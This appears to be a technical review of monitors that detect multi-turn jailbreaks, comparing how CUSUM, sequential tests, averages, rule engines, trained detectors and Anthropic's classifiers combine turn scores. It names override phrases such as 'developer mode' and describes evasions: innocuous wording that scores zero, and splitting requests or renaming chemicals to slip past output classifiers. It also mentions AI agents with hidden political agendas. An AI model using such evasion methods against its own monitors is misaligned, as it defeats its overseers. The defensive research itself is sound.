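A provider that sets separate thresholds for refusals and human review needs a single score for the conversation so far. Sequential tests compute this score by adding up log-likelihood ratios, but most published monitors use a fixed formula or a model trained to read the whole dialogue. A few instead track how the conversation develops, or check it against explicit rules.

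### Averages and peaks

The simplest formula averages the turn scores. Corll examined a version in which the last turn counts twice as much as the first, and proved that it cannot detect persistence, because a weighted average never exceeds the highest score in it. If every turn scores 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however many turns there are, and the monitor never raises an alarm. A sum of log-likelihood ratios can exceed its largest term, so weak evidence from many turns can add up to an alarm.

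Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. It is meant for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a chat model and must allow or block each request without calling a language model. The proxy compares each user message with lists of suspicious phrases in several categories. An instruction to enter "developer mode" counts as role confusion and scores 0.5, while a claim that an administrator has approved the request scores 0.3. The conversation's score is

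highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. There is a bonus of 0.2 if the scores keep rising over at least three turns, and one of 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

Suppose four user messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches belong to different categories. The highest score is 0.5, the share of matching turns adds 0.225 and the second category adds 0.15. The total is 0.875, so the proxy blocks the request. The weighted average of the same four scores is only 0.23.

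The formula, which takes microseconds to compute, detected 90.8% of 588 attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations. All the false alarms came from real ChatGPT conversations, such as ones where the user set up a role play.

The detection rate depends heavily on how the weights fit the attacks that Corll assembled. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the detection rate from 77% to 90%, because a group of attacks that scored 0.3 at every turn all reached the threshold. Corll reports choosing the factor on separate conversations, but the chart of that search shows the same numbers of attacks and benign conversations as the final test. The two sets may therefore overlap, which would inflate the results.

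The "peak + accumulation" formula also accumulates less than its name suggests, because it uses the share of suspicious turns, not their number. Four role-confusion messages out of four score 0.95, and so do twenty out of twenty. The score can even fall as the conversation continues. If a harmless user's second message contains a role-confusion phrase, the score is 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, and the proxy blocks the request. After two more ordinary messages, the score would have been 0.61. If Corll scored each conversation only once, at the end, a proxy that checks every request would have a false-alarm rate above 1.2%.

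If every turn in an attack scores zero, no formula for combining the scores can detect it. Corll's method missed every innocuously worded attack in SafeMTData and caught none in a second collection of social-engineering conversations. The headline results exclude both.

Another option is to use only the highest score. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) moved a window along the user's messages, scored the text in each position and kept the highest score. A one-message window gives the usual rule of flagging a conversation if any turn looks harmful, while longer windows include more history. The scores came from GradSafe, which calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make it answer "Sure" and compares that change with the one typical of unsafe prompts.

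In a test on 537 human-written jailbreaks, a classifier using a three-message window ranked an attack above a benign conversation 98% of the time when a language model had written the benign conversations. This fell to 76% with real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. With a threshold chosen on the model-written conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

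Windows of one message worked best on the real conversations, and longer windows did steadily worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary messages in a long window, which dilute the suspicious one. But the one-message window did no better than guessing on 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that escalates step by step. More context can therefore hurt a classifier that wasn't built for it, but a single message may contain no sign of an attack.

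### A score that carries risk forward

Ma and colleagues' defence, THRD, combines three judgements that a language model makes when prompted. One is a risk rating R for the latest message, from 1 to 5. The others are yes-or-no judgements of whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent and whether the last reply might help someone cause harm. The score is

R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where H combines the two yes-or-no judgements from the previous turn and is zero if both were "no". Suppose H is 2. A harmless-looking message with a rating of 1 then scores 3, and a message rated 3 scores 4. A message with the top rating of 5 still scores 5, because the history no longer makes a difference. The formula adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns.

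The model answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with safety restrictions between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. Once it refuses a message, it refuses every later one in the conversation.

This defence cut the success rate of X-Teaming, the attack planned by several AI agents, from 87–100% to 0.2–4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the judgements rather than the formula. When Ma and colleagues removed the judgement of the history on one of the two target models, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 26%. By contrast, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time with all seven versions of the formula they tried, but they tested these only on Tempest, which simpler defences also stop.

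The formula can work with judgements from only one turn back because the language model that makes them reads the whole conversation history. Shuffling the earlier turns barely weakened the defence against Tempest, whose success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The content of the user's requests seems to have mattered more than their order.

THRD takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card, which is too slow for most chat services. Its false alarm rate over a whole conversation is unknown, because Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on single questions. They used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The two models protected by THRD refused 12% and 19% of these questions, about three percentage points more than without it. In a conversation, one wrongful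 refusal would block everything that followed.

### Models that learn to read the whole dialogue

Hu and colleagues trained a model to do the combining. Reading a long conversation as one text is expensive, because a standard language model compares every word fragment with every other. For 24 messages of 256 fragments each, that means about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Their detector avoids most of this work in two stages:

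1. An encoder reads each message separately and produces a numerical summary of it. This takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer.
2. A smaller network compares the summaries with one another, looks back at individual words where they matter, and gives the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

The second stage learns how much weight each message deserves. Hu and colleagues tested what happens without parts of it, and compared the detector with general-purpose models, on 14,038 conversations:

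| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries, can't look back at words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at words, can't compare summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Averaging also does badly here, missing almost a quarter of the jailbreaks even though it used the same kind of encoder as the full detector. An average gives one harmful message among twenty only 5% of the weight, while the full detector can give it more. The full detector gave later messages more weight in jailbreaks than in benign conversations.

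The comparison with Claude is less informative. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on nearly 100,000 conversations, with kinds of attack and benign dialogue similar to those in the test set, and the general-purpose models had no such training. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but the gap between the detector and Claude could still be smaller on an unfamiliar attack.

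A bigger limitation for live monitoring is that they gave one verdict per conversation and did not test the turn-by-turn alarm they define. Checking after every message gives a benign user more chances to set off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate in live use is probably higher than 2.8%.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) measured alarms at every turn. Its method, JDPI, trains an encoder to place harmful and benign texts far apart, then groups the examples of each kind into clusters, whose centres are called *prototypes*. JDPI classifies a new text as harmful if it is close enough to a harmful prototype relative to the nearest benign one. It combines evidence across turns by joining the user's messages so far into one text.

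The test used attacks that hide harmful words behind a substitution code and spread the instructions over several messages. About half of the benign conversations contained toxic vocabulary, so they were unusually hard to recognise as harmless. In the first two rows, one flag at any turn was enough to flag the conversation:

| Text that JDPI scored | Benign flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
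| Latest message, at every turn | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| All user messages so far, at every turn | 22.0% | 4.2% |
| The whole request as a single prompt, once | 11.0% | 9.9% |

Reading the history reduced both kinds of error. This is the opposite of what Sheta and colleagues found, perhaps because a coded message makes little sense without the earlier one that explains the code. The last row suggests that repeated checking increases false alarms, since scoring at every turn produced twice as many as scoring once. The comparison is rough because the single prompt is worded differently from the messages.

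A second classifier, which used the same encoder, had a false alarm rate of 10.7% on whole requests. With the same threshold applied at every turn, it flagged all the benign conversations. A provider that calibrates a threshold on complete conversations and then applies it to partial ones could make the same mistake.

A provider would have to recalibrate JDPI's score before using it as a likelihood ratio. The score looks like a probability, and its log-odds are the difference between the two distances divided by a constant, but Qiu and Li chose that constant for accuracy rather than calibration.

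In form, *TRACE* is closer to a test of two hypotheses. It trains the chat model itself to write an assessment before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as splitting up a task or claiming authority, and rates the plausibility of a benign and a malicious reading of the conversation, each from 1 to 10. It then gives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or declines. Averaged over seven attack methods, the attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the rate with the best alternative defence was 31.4%. The model still complied with 93.3% of the harmless but sensitive requests in other benchmarks.

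The two ratings resemble the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, but they aren't calibrated to how often benign and malicious users write such conversations. Ratings of 8 and 4 don't mean that an attacker is twice as likely as a benign user to write the conversation. The model also combines the two ratings into a risk score without a fixed formula.

### The shape of a conversation

*PsychoPass* represents each message as a point in a high-dimensional space, so a conversation becomes a path. It measures properties of the path, such as its length, its directness and the timing of sudden jumps, without checking whether any message is harmful. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether an attack succeeds. On 7,525 conversations produced by Crescendo, the classifier ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99.1% of the time.

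Nearly all of this success came from differences in conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas a failed attack ran to the limit of eight. The classifier did just as well without the number of turns, because the path's length also grows with every message. A live monitor could not use this signal, because the final length is unknown while the conversation is still going.

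When the comparison covered only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the figure fell to between 65% and 70%. With only the first two turns, it was 61%. Assuming the measurements follow normal distributions, *PsychoPass* attributes about 95% of the original separation, measured as a squared distance, to conversation length.

Even the smaller figure doesn't show that the method can detect attackers. Every conversation in the data was an attack, so the classifier learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones. Ordinary conversations might follow paths much like those of either kind.

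Length can distort the results of other monitors in the same way. All the attacks in one collection in Hu and colleagues' benchmark have the same length, so a trained detector might recognise some of them by length alone. Sheta and colleagues guarded against this by choosing real benign conversations with the same distribution of lengths as the attacks.

### Explicit rules

Li and colleagues' SpecGuard combines turns by rules that a person can read. It reduces each turn to a set of 15 possible facts, for example that the user states a harmful objective, that the reply gives procedural detail or that the reply is an effective refusal. Text patterns extract these facts without a language model. Ten rules then define forbidden combinations, four within a single turn and six across two adjacent turns. One of them works like this:

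1. Wait for a turn in which the user states a harmful objective.
2. At the next turn, raise the alarm if the user asks to continue and the reply gives substantive, specific help without refusing.
3. Otherwise, go back to waiting, or repeat step 2 if this turn also states a harmful objective.

The monitor only has to store which step each rule has reached. It connects turns that are further apart by using facts about the history, such as whether an earlier harmful objective is still active.

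SpecGuard caught 98.4% of the unsafe dialogues in the Chinese part of SafeDialBench and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe ones. On the English part, it caught 96.9% but wrongly flagged 10.7%. On SafeMTData, it caught 90.7% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. The rules that link two turns caught 184 SafeMTData attacks that the single-turn rules missed, with five more false alarms. The check takes about 14 milliseconds per turn without a graphics card.

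Corll's method also relies on text patterns, yet it caught none of the SafeMTData attacks. Its patterns match attempts to override the model's instructions, which those attacks don't contain. SpecGuard's patterns match harmful subjects and practical help, and they cover the model's replies as well as the user's messages. The information a monitor extracts from each turn can therefore matter more than how it combines the results.

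Unlike CUSUM, a rule does not accumulate weak evidence, so a conversation that almost satisfies the rule ten times raises no alarm. But each alarm identifies the rule, the turns and the words that triggered it, so a human reviewer knows what to check.

Li and colleagues prove that the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the extracted facts satisfy one of the rules. The proof doesn't cover how those facts are extracted from the text. If a pattern misclassifies a safety lecture as procedural help, the monitor correctly applies its rules to a false statement. The 10.7% false alarm rate is therefore consistent with the theorem.

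### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. A user could tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, and the output classifier would receive only text about flavourings. Attackers also split a harmful question across pieces of code and asked the model to reassemble it.

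The replacement, called an *exchange classifier*, reads the reply together with the preceding conversation and repeats the check as the model writes. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, but the difference could be due to chance. If the new classifier were no better than the old one, testers would still find two or fewer weaknesses in that many attempts about one time in five.

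Reading more context also took about 50% more compute than the older design. The linear probe in the current system avoids most of that extra computation by forwarding only suspicious exchanges. According to Anthropic, the first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, while the current system adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

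Averaging is useful in this system. The probe scores every word fragment of the reply, and its training averages neighbouring scores so that one odd fragment can't make a whole reply look harmful. The final decision also uses a weighted average, with 55% for the probe and 45% for the exchange classifier, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. Corll's ceiling does little harm here because the two classifiers judge the same exchange. Adding their scores as if they were independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

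Anthropic's summary gives the rate of wrongful refusals per query, not per conversation. If every query carried the same 0.05% risk, at most 0.5% of benign ten-query conversations would include one. The true figure could be much lower if a few users account for most of these refusals. The summary doesn't report how many harmful conversations the system misses in live use. That number would be hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of such conversations.

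### Which systems guarantee a limit on false alarms?

None of these systems guarantees a limit on false alarms over a whole conversation. The published rates are measurements on particular data, and most don't measure what a provider needs to know, which is the share of benign conversations that ever set off an alarm. Qiu and Li's 22% measures this, and so do Li and colleagues' rates, because a SpecGuard rule that has triggered once stays triggered. Hu and colleagues instead score each conversation once, Ma and colleagues count refusals of single questions, and Anthropic counts queries.

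A provider could add a guarantee to most of these monitors by calibrating the threshold on the highest score each benign conversation reaches, as E-valuator does. SpecGuard normally outputs only a yes or no, but Li and colleagues also calculate how close a conversation comes to satisfying a rule, and a provider could calibrate a threshold on that number instead.

However, a strict limit on false alarms could make a monitor miss many more attacks. Hu and colleagues' detector caught 92% of jailbreaks, but its false alarm rate was 28 times a limit of 0.1%, and it checked each conversation only once, at the end.

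## Do sequential tests outperform simple thresholds in experiments?

A fair comparison between a sequential test and a simple threshold gives both the same risk scores and sets both to the same false alarm rate. Any difference in which attacks they catch, or how soon, then comes from how each method combines the scores. Few published experiments meet both conditions.

### CUSUM on a model's hidden states

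*SafeDream* describes a monitor of the same name that tries to raise the alarm before a chat model gives a harmful reply. It reads the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. These are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the conversation. After each user message, and before the model replies, the monitor works like this:

1. It compresses the hidden state into 69 numbers. Five of them measure how far the state points in directions that earlier research linked to refusing harmful requests.
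2. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score.
3. CUSUM adds up the log-odds of the scores, after subtracting their average in benign conversations.
4. If the sum reaches the threshold, the monitor raises the alarm.
5. If the sum is in a grey zone below the threshold, the monitor simulates how the conversation might continue.

The simulation uses a second network to predict the next compressed state, rather than text, from the current state and a user message. The monitor draws random messages from past attacks and predicts eight continuations of three turns each, then does the same with messages from benign conversations. If the CUSUM ends up much higher with the attack messages than with the benign ones, the monitor raises the alarm early. The reasoning is that further attack messages will strongly affect a model close to complying.

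The paper defines the compliance point as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. It measures speed by *detection lead*, which is the turn of the compliance point minus the turn of the alarm. If the alarm comes at turn 4 and the first harmful reply at turn 5, the lead is one turn. The main test used XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 attack conversations of about five turns each, generated by a team of AI agents.

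| Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDream without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| SafeDream without simulation | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| SafeDream simulating attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| TARS | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| WildGuard | 72.6% | 22.4% | −0.53 |

SafeDream had a lead of 1.20 turns on SafeDialBench, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%, and a lead of 1.06 turns on SafeMTData, with a false alarm rate of 8.0%. TARS, the strongest competitor, trains the chat model itself to be safer, and the researchers counted each of the model's refusals as an alarm. TARS had fewer false alarms than SafeDream on all three benchmarks, but its alarms came later.

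WildGuard is a guard model that judges one turn at a time, and all five guard models in the comparison had negative leads. This is partly because of how lead was measured. WildGuard judged the model's replies in this test, so it could not flag a harmful reply before the model had written it, and its lead on such a reply is zero at best. A provider that checks each reply before the user sees it would still stop the harm with a lead of zero. Each guard also ran at its default threshold, so the comparison doesn't control for false alarm rates.

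An average lead can hide late alarms, just as an average delay can. A monitor that raised the alarm at the first turn of every conversation, benign or not, would have the highest possible lead. Lead is also undefined for an attack that never sets off an alarm, and SafeDream missed 11% of the attacks in XGuard-Train.

SafeDream's lead depends heavily on how many classifiers must agree that a reply is harmful. If one is enough, the compliance point comes earlier and the lead is −1.53 turns, meaning the warning comes after that point. If all three must agree, the lead is +1.54 turns. SafeDream has the largest lead of the methods tested under each definition, so its rank is fairly secure, but whether it warns before the harm depends on which classifiers are right.

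### Did CUSUM improve SafeDream?

Without CUSUM, the monitor caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but it flagged nearly twice as many benign conversations. The paper concludes that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But raising the threshold also suppresses false alarms, and the paper doesn't compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate.

A rough calculation suggests that raising the threshold might have worked as well as adding CUSUM. If the scores of attacks and of benign conversations follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two results in the table lie on the same trade-off curve. With its threshold raised until it flagged 7.9% of benign conversations, the version without CUSUM would catch about 89% of attacks, the same as the full system. The lead of the version without CUSUM would also shrink, but we can't tell from the published figures whether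 it would fall below 1.11.

The evidence for the simulation is stronger, because the monitor caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms without it. But the simulation can only add alarms to those that CUSUM raises, so removing it alone could not have increased the false alarms. The version without it must also have had a different threshold or a differently trained risk score, and either could explain part of the difference in performance.

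SafeDream is also an imperfect test of CUSUM as the theory describes it, because it counts early messages repeatedly and lacks the downward drift that CUSUM relies on while the user is benign. It subtracts the benign average from each score, so the sum tends neither to rise nor to fall. Because the sum can't go below zero, random fluctuations gradually push it up in a long benign conversation, though this probably matters little over five turns.

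The researchers argue that much of the evidence of an attack is in the order of the turns. Their network ranked an attack above a benign conversation 91% of the time, but only 63% after they shuffled the turns. That drop would be more convincing if they had also trained a network on shuffled conversations, because a network trained only on correctly ordered conversations may do badly on shuffled ones even if the order contains no evidence of an attack.

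GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations used to measure the false alarm rates. For each attack, it wrote one on the same topic with a similar number of turns, so that a detector couldn't rely on the topic alone. The three safety classifiers then checked every turn, and GPT-4o replaced any conversation they flagged. This removed the harmless conversations most likely to look dangerous, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, so the false alarm rate with real users is probably higher than 7.9%.

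### CUSUM within a single prompt

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) provides better evidence that accumulation can help, though not for conversations. Its detector, CPD Online, looks for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an automated search adds to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The change-point is where the suffix starts.

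The detector uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or word fragment). It computes the median and typical spread of the entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the provider puts before every request. It then measures how far the entropy at each token of the user's message is above or below that median, and runs CUSUM on these differences. When the sum reaches the threshold, the detector uses the sum's last reset to estimate where the suffix begins.

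The test used 1,012 attacks from five suffix-writing programs and 1,012 benign prompts on each of six open-weight models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the benign prompts so that their average *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, matched that of the attacks designed to read fluently. The main competing method averaged this unpredictability over short windows of text and raised an alarm if any window's average exceeded a threshold.

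The comparison used F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks caught. Flagging every prompt in this test would give an F1 of 0.67. CPD Online scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and the best window for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The gap was largest on LLaMA-2-7B, where CPD Online scored 0.82 and the best window scored 0.74. The two methods were practically tied on Vicuna-7B.

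Another test on LLaMA-2-7B kept the signal fixed and changed only the method. With the entropy signal, a single-token threshold had an F1 of 0.70 and CUSUM had 0.82. With surprise as the signal, the scores were 0.73 and 0.87, and longer windows barely improved on the single-token threshold. Accumulating the signal with CUSUM therefore raised F1 by 12 to 14 points, and surprise, the simpler signal, did better than the entropy signal the detector uses.

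CPD Online was also good at finding the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged set off the alarm inside a suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windows. All of CPD Online's other alarms came from benign prompts. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it flagged roughly a fifth of the benign prompts, which is far too many for it to block prompts by itself.

CPD Online can instead decide which prompts a slower guard model should check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, it reduced calls to two versions of Llama Guard by 22.3% and 16.7% at the thresholds with the best F1. Other thresholds with the same F1 to two decimal places reduced calls by 42.2% and 33.8%, compared with 18.2% and 13.5% for the best windows. These reductions are modest compared with those from the linear probe in Anthropic's system, but the two systems handled very different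 traffic.

Some of CUSUM's advantage may come from the length of the prompts. The detector subtracts a constant, called slack, from its running sum at every token. The main results use a slack of zero, but a slack of −0.5, which adds to the sum at every token, improved the F1 score on all six models. This raises the sum most for long prompts, so the detector may be responding to length if the attacks were longer than the benign prompts. Alternatively, ordinary user text might have lower entropy than the system prompt, in which case a negative slack would correct the baseline.

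The advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack program while setting the threshold and then tested on that program, CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below that of the best windows. They do not claim that their detector is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend strongly on each other.

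This method detects machine-optimised text rather than intent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that ordinary and malicious requests both have entropy close to that of the system prompt, and that the entropy shifts when the machine-optimised text begins. The four questions about burglary in the small town would probably cause no such shift. The detector can also gather evidence over many tokens, while a conversation monitor may have only five turns.

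### Calibrated thresholds against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared calibrated thresholds with sequential tests on actual dialogues. Both kinds of monitor used the same scores and calibration data. Two of the monitors used fixed thresholds, one calibrated to limit the false alarm rate on average and the other to limit it with high probability. The two sequential monitors were versions of E-valuator, one with the threshold from Ville's inequality and the other with a threshold chosen from held-out data.

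The dialogues came from people Anthropic had asked to provoke harmful replies, and each attempt was rated for how far it succeeded. At every turn, Llama Guard estimated the probability that the conversation so far was safe. The researchers also tested the monitors on solutions to mathematics problems and on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. For FineHarm, a specially trained classifier scored each reply token by token.

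All four monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both sets of harmful exchanges. E-valuator with the data-driven threshold caught the most harmful dialogues in the red-teaming data, while the fixed thresholds caught the most in FineHarm. The fixed thresholds raised alarms earlier in both datasets. Schirmer and colleagues describe their simple design as competitive with the more advanced monitors, which is fair given the mixed results.

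The difference in speed on the red-teaming dialogues is hard to interpret because the researchers averaged each monitor's delay only over the harmful dialogues it caught. Suppose there are 100 attacks of ten turns each. One monitor catches 40 easy attacks at turn 2 and misses the rest, so its average alarm comes after 20% of the conversation. Another catches the same 40 at turn 2 and 40 harder ones at turn 8, so its average is 50%. The second monitor looks much slower, even though it catches the easy attacks just as early and catches twice as many attacks in total.

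If each miss counts as the full length of the conversation, the averages become 68% for the first monitor and 60% for the second, and the order reverses. E-valuator's later alarms in the red-teaming data may therefore come partly from difficult dialogues that the thresholds missed. This explanation doesn't work for FineHarm, where the thresholds caught more cases and still raised their alarms earlier.

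The choice of score made a larger difference than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases on FineHarm, using its specially trained classifier, but never reached 80% on the red-teaming dialogues, using Llama Guard. The mathematics test is a cleaner comparison because the problems stayed the same. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that used a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions. When the score was the model's own confidence, all four monitors caught around half.

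### A better score or more accumulation?

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much accumulating the score contributes, apart from the quality of the score itself. The task was to detect when a language model starts making things up. Of the 2,700 texts, 943 contained at least one invention. Itkin set the detectors to an average run length of 100 tokens, which is a loose limit because a typical text was about 120 tokens long.

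| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, threshold on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear classifier, threshold on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector is about 19 tokens faster than the slowest. Replacing the linear classifier with a non-linear one accounts for 12.9 tokens of that difference, and adding CUSUM to the non-linear classifier accounts for another 4.5. The remaining gain comes from using a recurrent network that remembers earlier tokens, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

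The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, so its delay may be short partly because those onsets were easier to detect. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

CUSUM can do worse than a simple threshold. In one version, Itkin used likelihood ratios that assumed the 33 measurements for each token were independent and normally distributed. This version took about 41 tokens to make a detection, longer than the linear classifier took without accumulation. Because the assumption was wrong, the sum collected mostly noise.

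A longer conversation doesn't help a detector if the signal it monitors doesn't respond to the problem. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran CUSUM and four other change detectors on 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to keep track of budgets or stock. The model's accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Measures that don't require a known correct answer, such as the similarity of repeated replies, hardly fell or even rose, because the model had become consistently wrong. None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. In simulations, a single 100-turn dialogue was enough to detect only very large drops.

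Accumulating evidence works better on long streams of reliable measurements. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways to detect when a language model that grades other models' answers changes its standards. In streams without a change, an e-process raised a false alarm 3% of the time, while a repeated significance test on recent data, which the paper calls the industry default, did so 67% to 75% of the time. A calibrated relative of CUSUM kept false alarms within its limit but missed a subtle change that the e-process usually found. The repeated test did badly because it didn't allow for repeated checking, so its result doesn't show that a calibrated threshold would also do badly.

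A long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject can build up a high total score. *HoneyRoute* (2026), which describes a system that sends suspected attackers to a decoy model, found that a rising trend in the scores separated gradual escalation from ordinary conversations, while their accumulated level did not. The trend detector caught all 14 attacks in one test and flagged 3.3% of benign conversations. On four human-written escalating conversations, the system's ordinary single-turn check raised the alarm at the first message. These samples are tiny, but they show that some multi-turn attacks can be detected without accumulating scores across messages.

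A test that keeps a running total may also be equivalent to a simple threshold. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) introduces DART, which adds up the changes in an AI agent's hidden state along a direction associated with risk. Since these changes sum to the latest state minus the first, DART's alarm is equivalent to a threshold on how far the state has moved in that direction since the start, regardless of the path it took.

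DART still uses the largest individual change to find the step that probably caused the problem. The method also had to separate risk from ordinary work, since an agent's state moves whenever it uses tools. Removing only the average benign movement let DART rank risky runs above benign ones 75% of the time. Removing one more direction of ordinary variation raised this to 91%.

### The missing test of the SPRT

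No published experiment appears to test Wald's SPRT as a detector of malicious users in conversations. Researchers have used it with language models mainly to save computing time. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses it to stop a debate between several models once they have clearly agreed or clearly failed to. *ConSol* (2025) uses it to stop asking a model the same question once one answer has a convincing majority. Stopping at the lower boundary is much safer in these uses than in misuse detection, where a malicious user can exploit a decision to stop checking.

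Bot-Mod, from *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), is probably the closest approach to a likelihood-ratio test on dialogue. It questions AI agents on a social network to find out whether they have a hidden purpose, such as pushing a political agenda while sounding even-handed. For each possible purpose, Bot-Mod instructs a language model to pursue it and calculates how likely that model would be to give the agent's answer. It then updates the probability of each purpose by Bayes' rule.

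Bot-Mod assumes that an agent's answers are independent for a given purpose, although they come from the same conversation. It reduces the weight of the evidence by a factor fitted to labelled data, which could partly correct for the dependence between answers. When the questioning ends, it flags the agent if the malicious purposes have a combined probability of at least one half. Wald's boundaries would let it stop questioning sooner in clear cases. A chat provider could calculate similar likelihoods for a user's messages, but it would need a model that imitates benign and malicious users realistically, and it usually can't choose the questions.

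### When does accumulation help?

Adding up risk scores across turns helps only with some kinds of signal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a benign user's risk scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a conversation lasts five turns. One monitor flags a conversation if its highest score crosses a threshold, and the other does so if the sum of all five scores crosses its own threshold. Each monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations.

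| Scores in an attack | Caught by highest score | Caught by sum |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn averages 1 point higher, with independent variation | 14% | 46% |
| One turn averages 3 points higher and the others look benign | 55% | 16% |
| The first score averages 1 point higher and every later turn repeats it | 9% | 9% |

In the first case, every turn adds a little new evidence, and the sum detects three times as many attacks. In the second, the four ordinary turns hide the suspicious one, and CUSUM's resets would recover only some of this loss. The third case assumes that benign users' scores repeat in the same way, so the sum is five times the first score and adds no information.

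Scores from a conversation-level classifier fall between the first case and the third. Each score reflects most of the evidence behind the previous one, so a calibrated threshold on the latest score may already use nearly all the evidence. Accumulating scores can help more when a provider's classifier doesn't read the history, to save compute, provided that most turns contain at least weak evidence of the attack.

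## What happens when ordinary users change topic and tone?

A monitor that adds up weak evidence of misuse also does so for harmless users. Wald's test and CUSUM assume that all benign users draw flags at the same known rate, but this assumption fails in three ways. Rates differ between users, such as a nurse and an accountant. They can change within a conversation, as when a user moves from recipes to a murder scene. They also change over months as the mix of users shifts and the provider updates the chat model or the classifier.

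### A novelist flagged on every fifth turn

Take the classifier that flags 5% of benign turns and 30% of malicious ones. A flag adds 1.7918 to CUSUM's running sum W, and a quiet turn subtracts 0.3054. If the classifier flags a share q of someone's turns, the average change per turn, before any resets, is

1.7918q − 0.3054(1 − q)

This equals zero when q = 0.3054/(1.7918 + 0.3054), or 14.6%. W therefore tends to rise for anyone with a flag rate above that, whatever their intentions. The alarm threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it only delays the false alarm.

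Suppose the classifier flags 20% of a novelist's or security researcher's turns. W then gains 0.114 per turn on average, and at that rate it would reach a threshold of 9.21 after about 81 turns. The true average is nearer 65 turns, because the resets at zero cancel some of the downward steps.

| Share of turns flagged | Average change per turn | Average turns before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.20 | roughly 100,000 |
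| 10% | −0.10 | about 1,200 |
| 14.6% | 0 | about 180 |
| 20% | +0.11 | about 65 |

Few conversations last 65 turns, but the novelist can set off a false alarm in shorter ones too. With a threshold of 8.70, a user with a 5% flag rate has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over twenty turns, while the novelist's chance is about 9%. Over ten such conversations, the novelist's chance of at least one false alarm is more than 60%.

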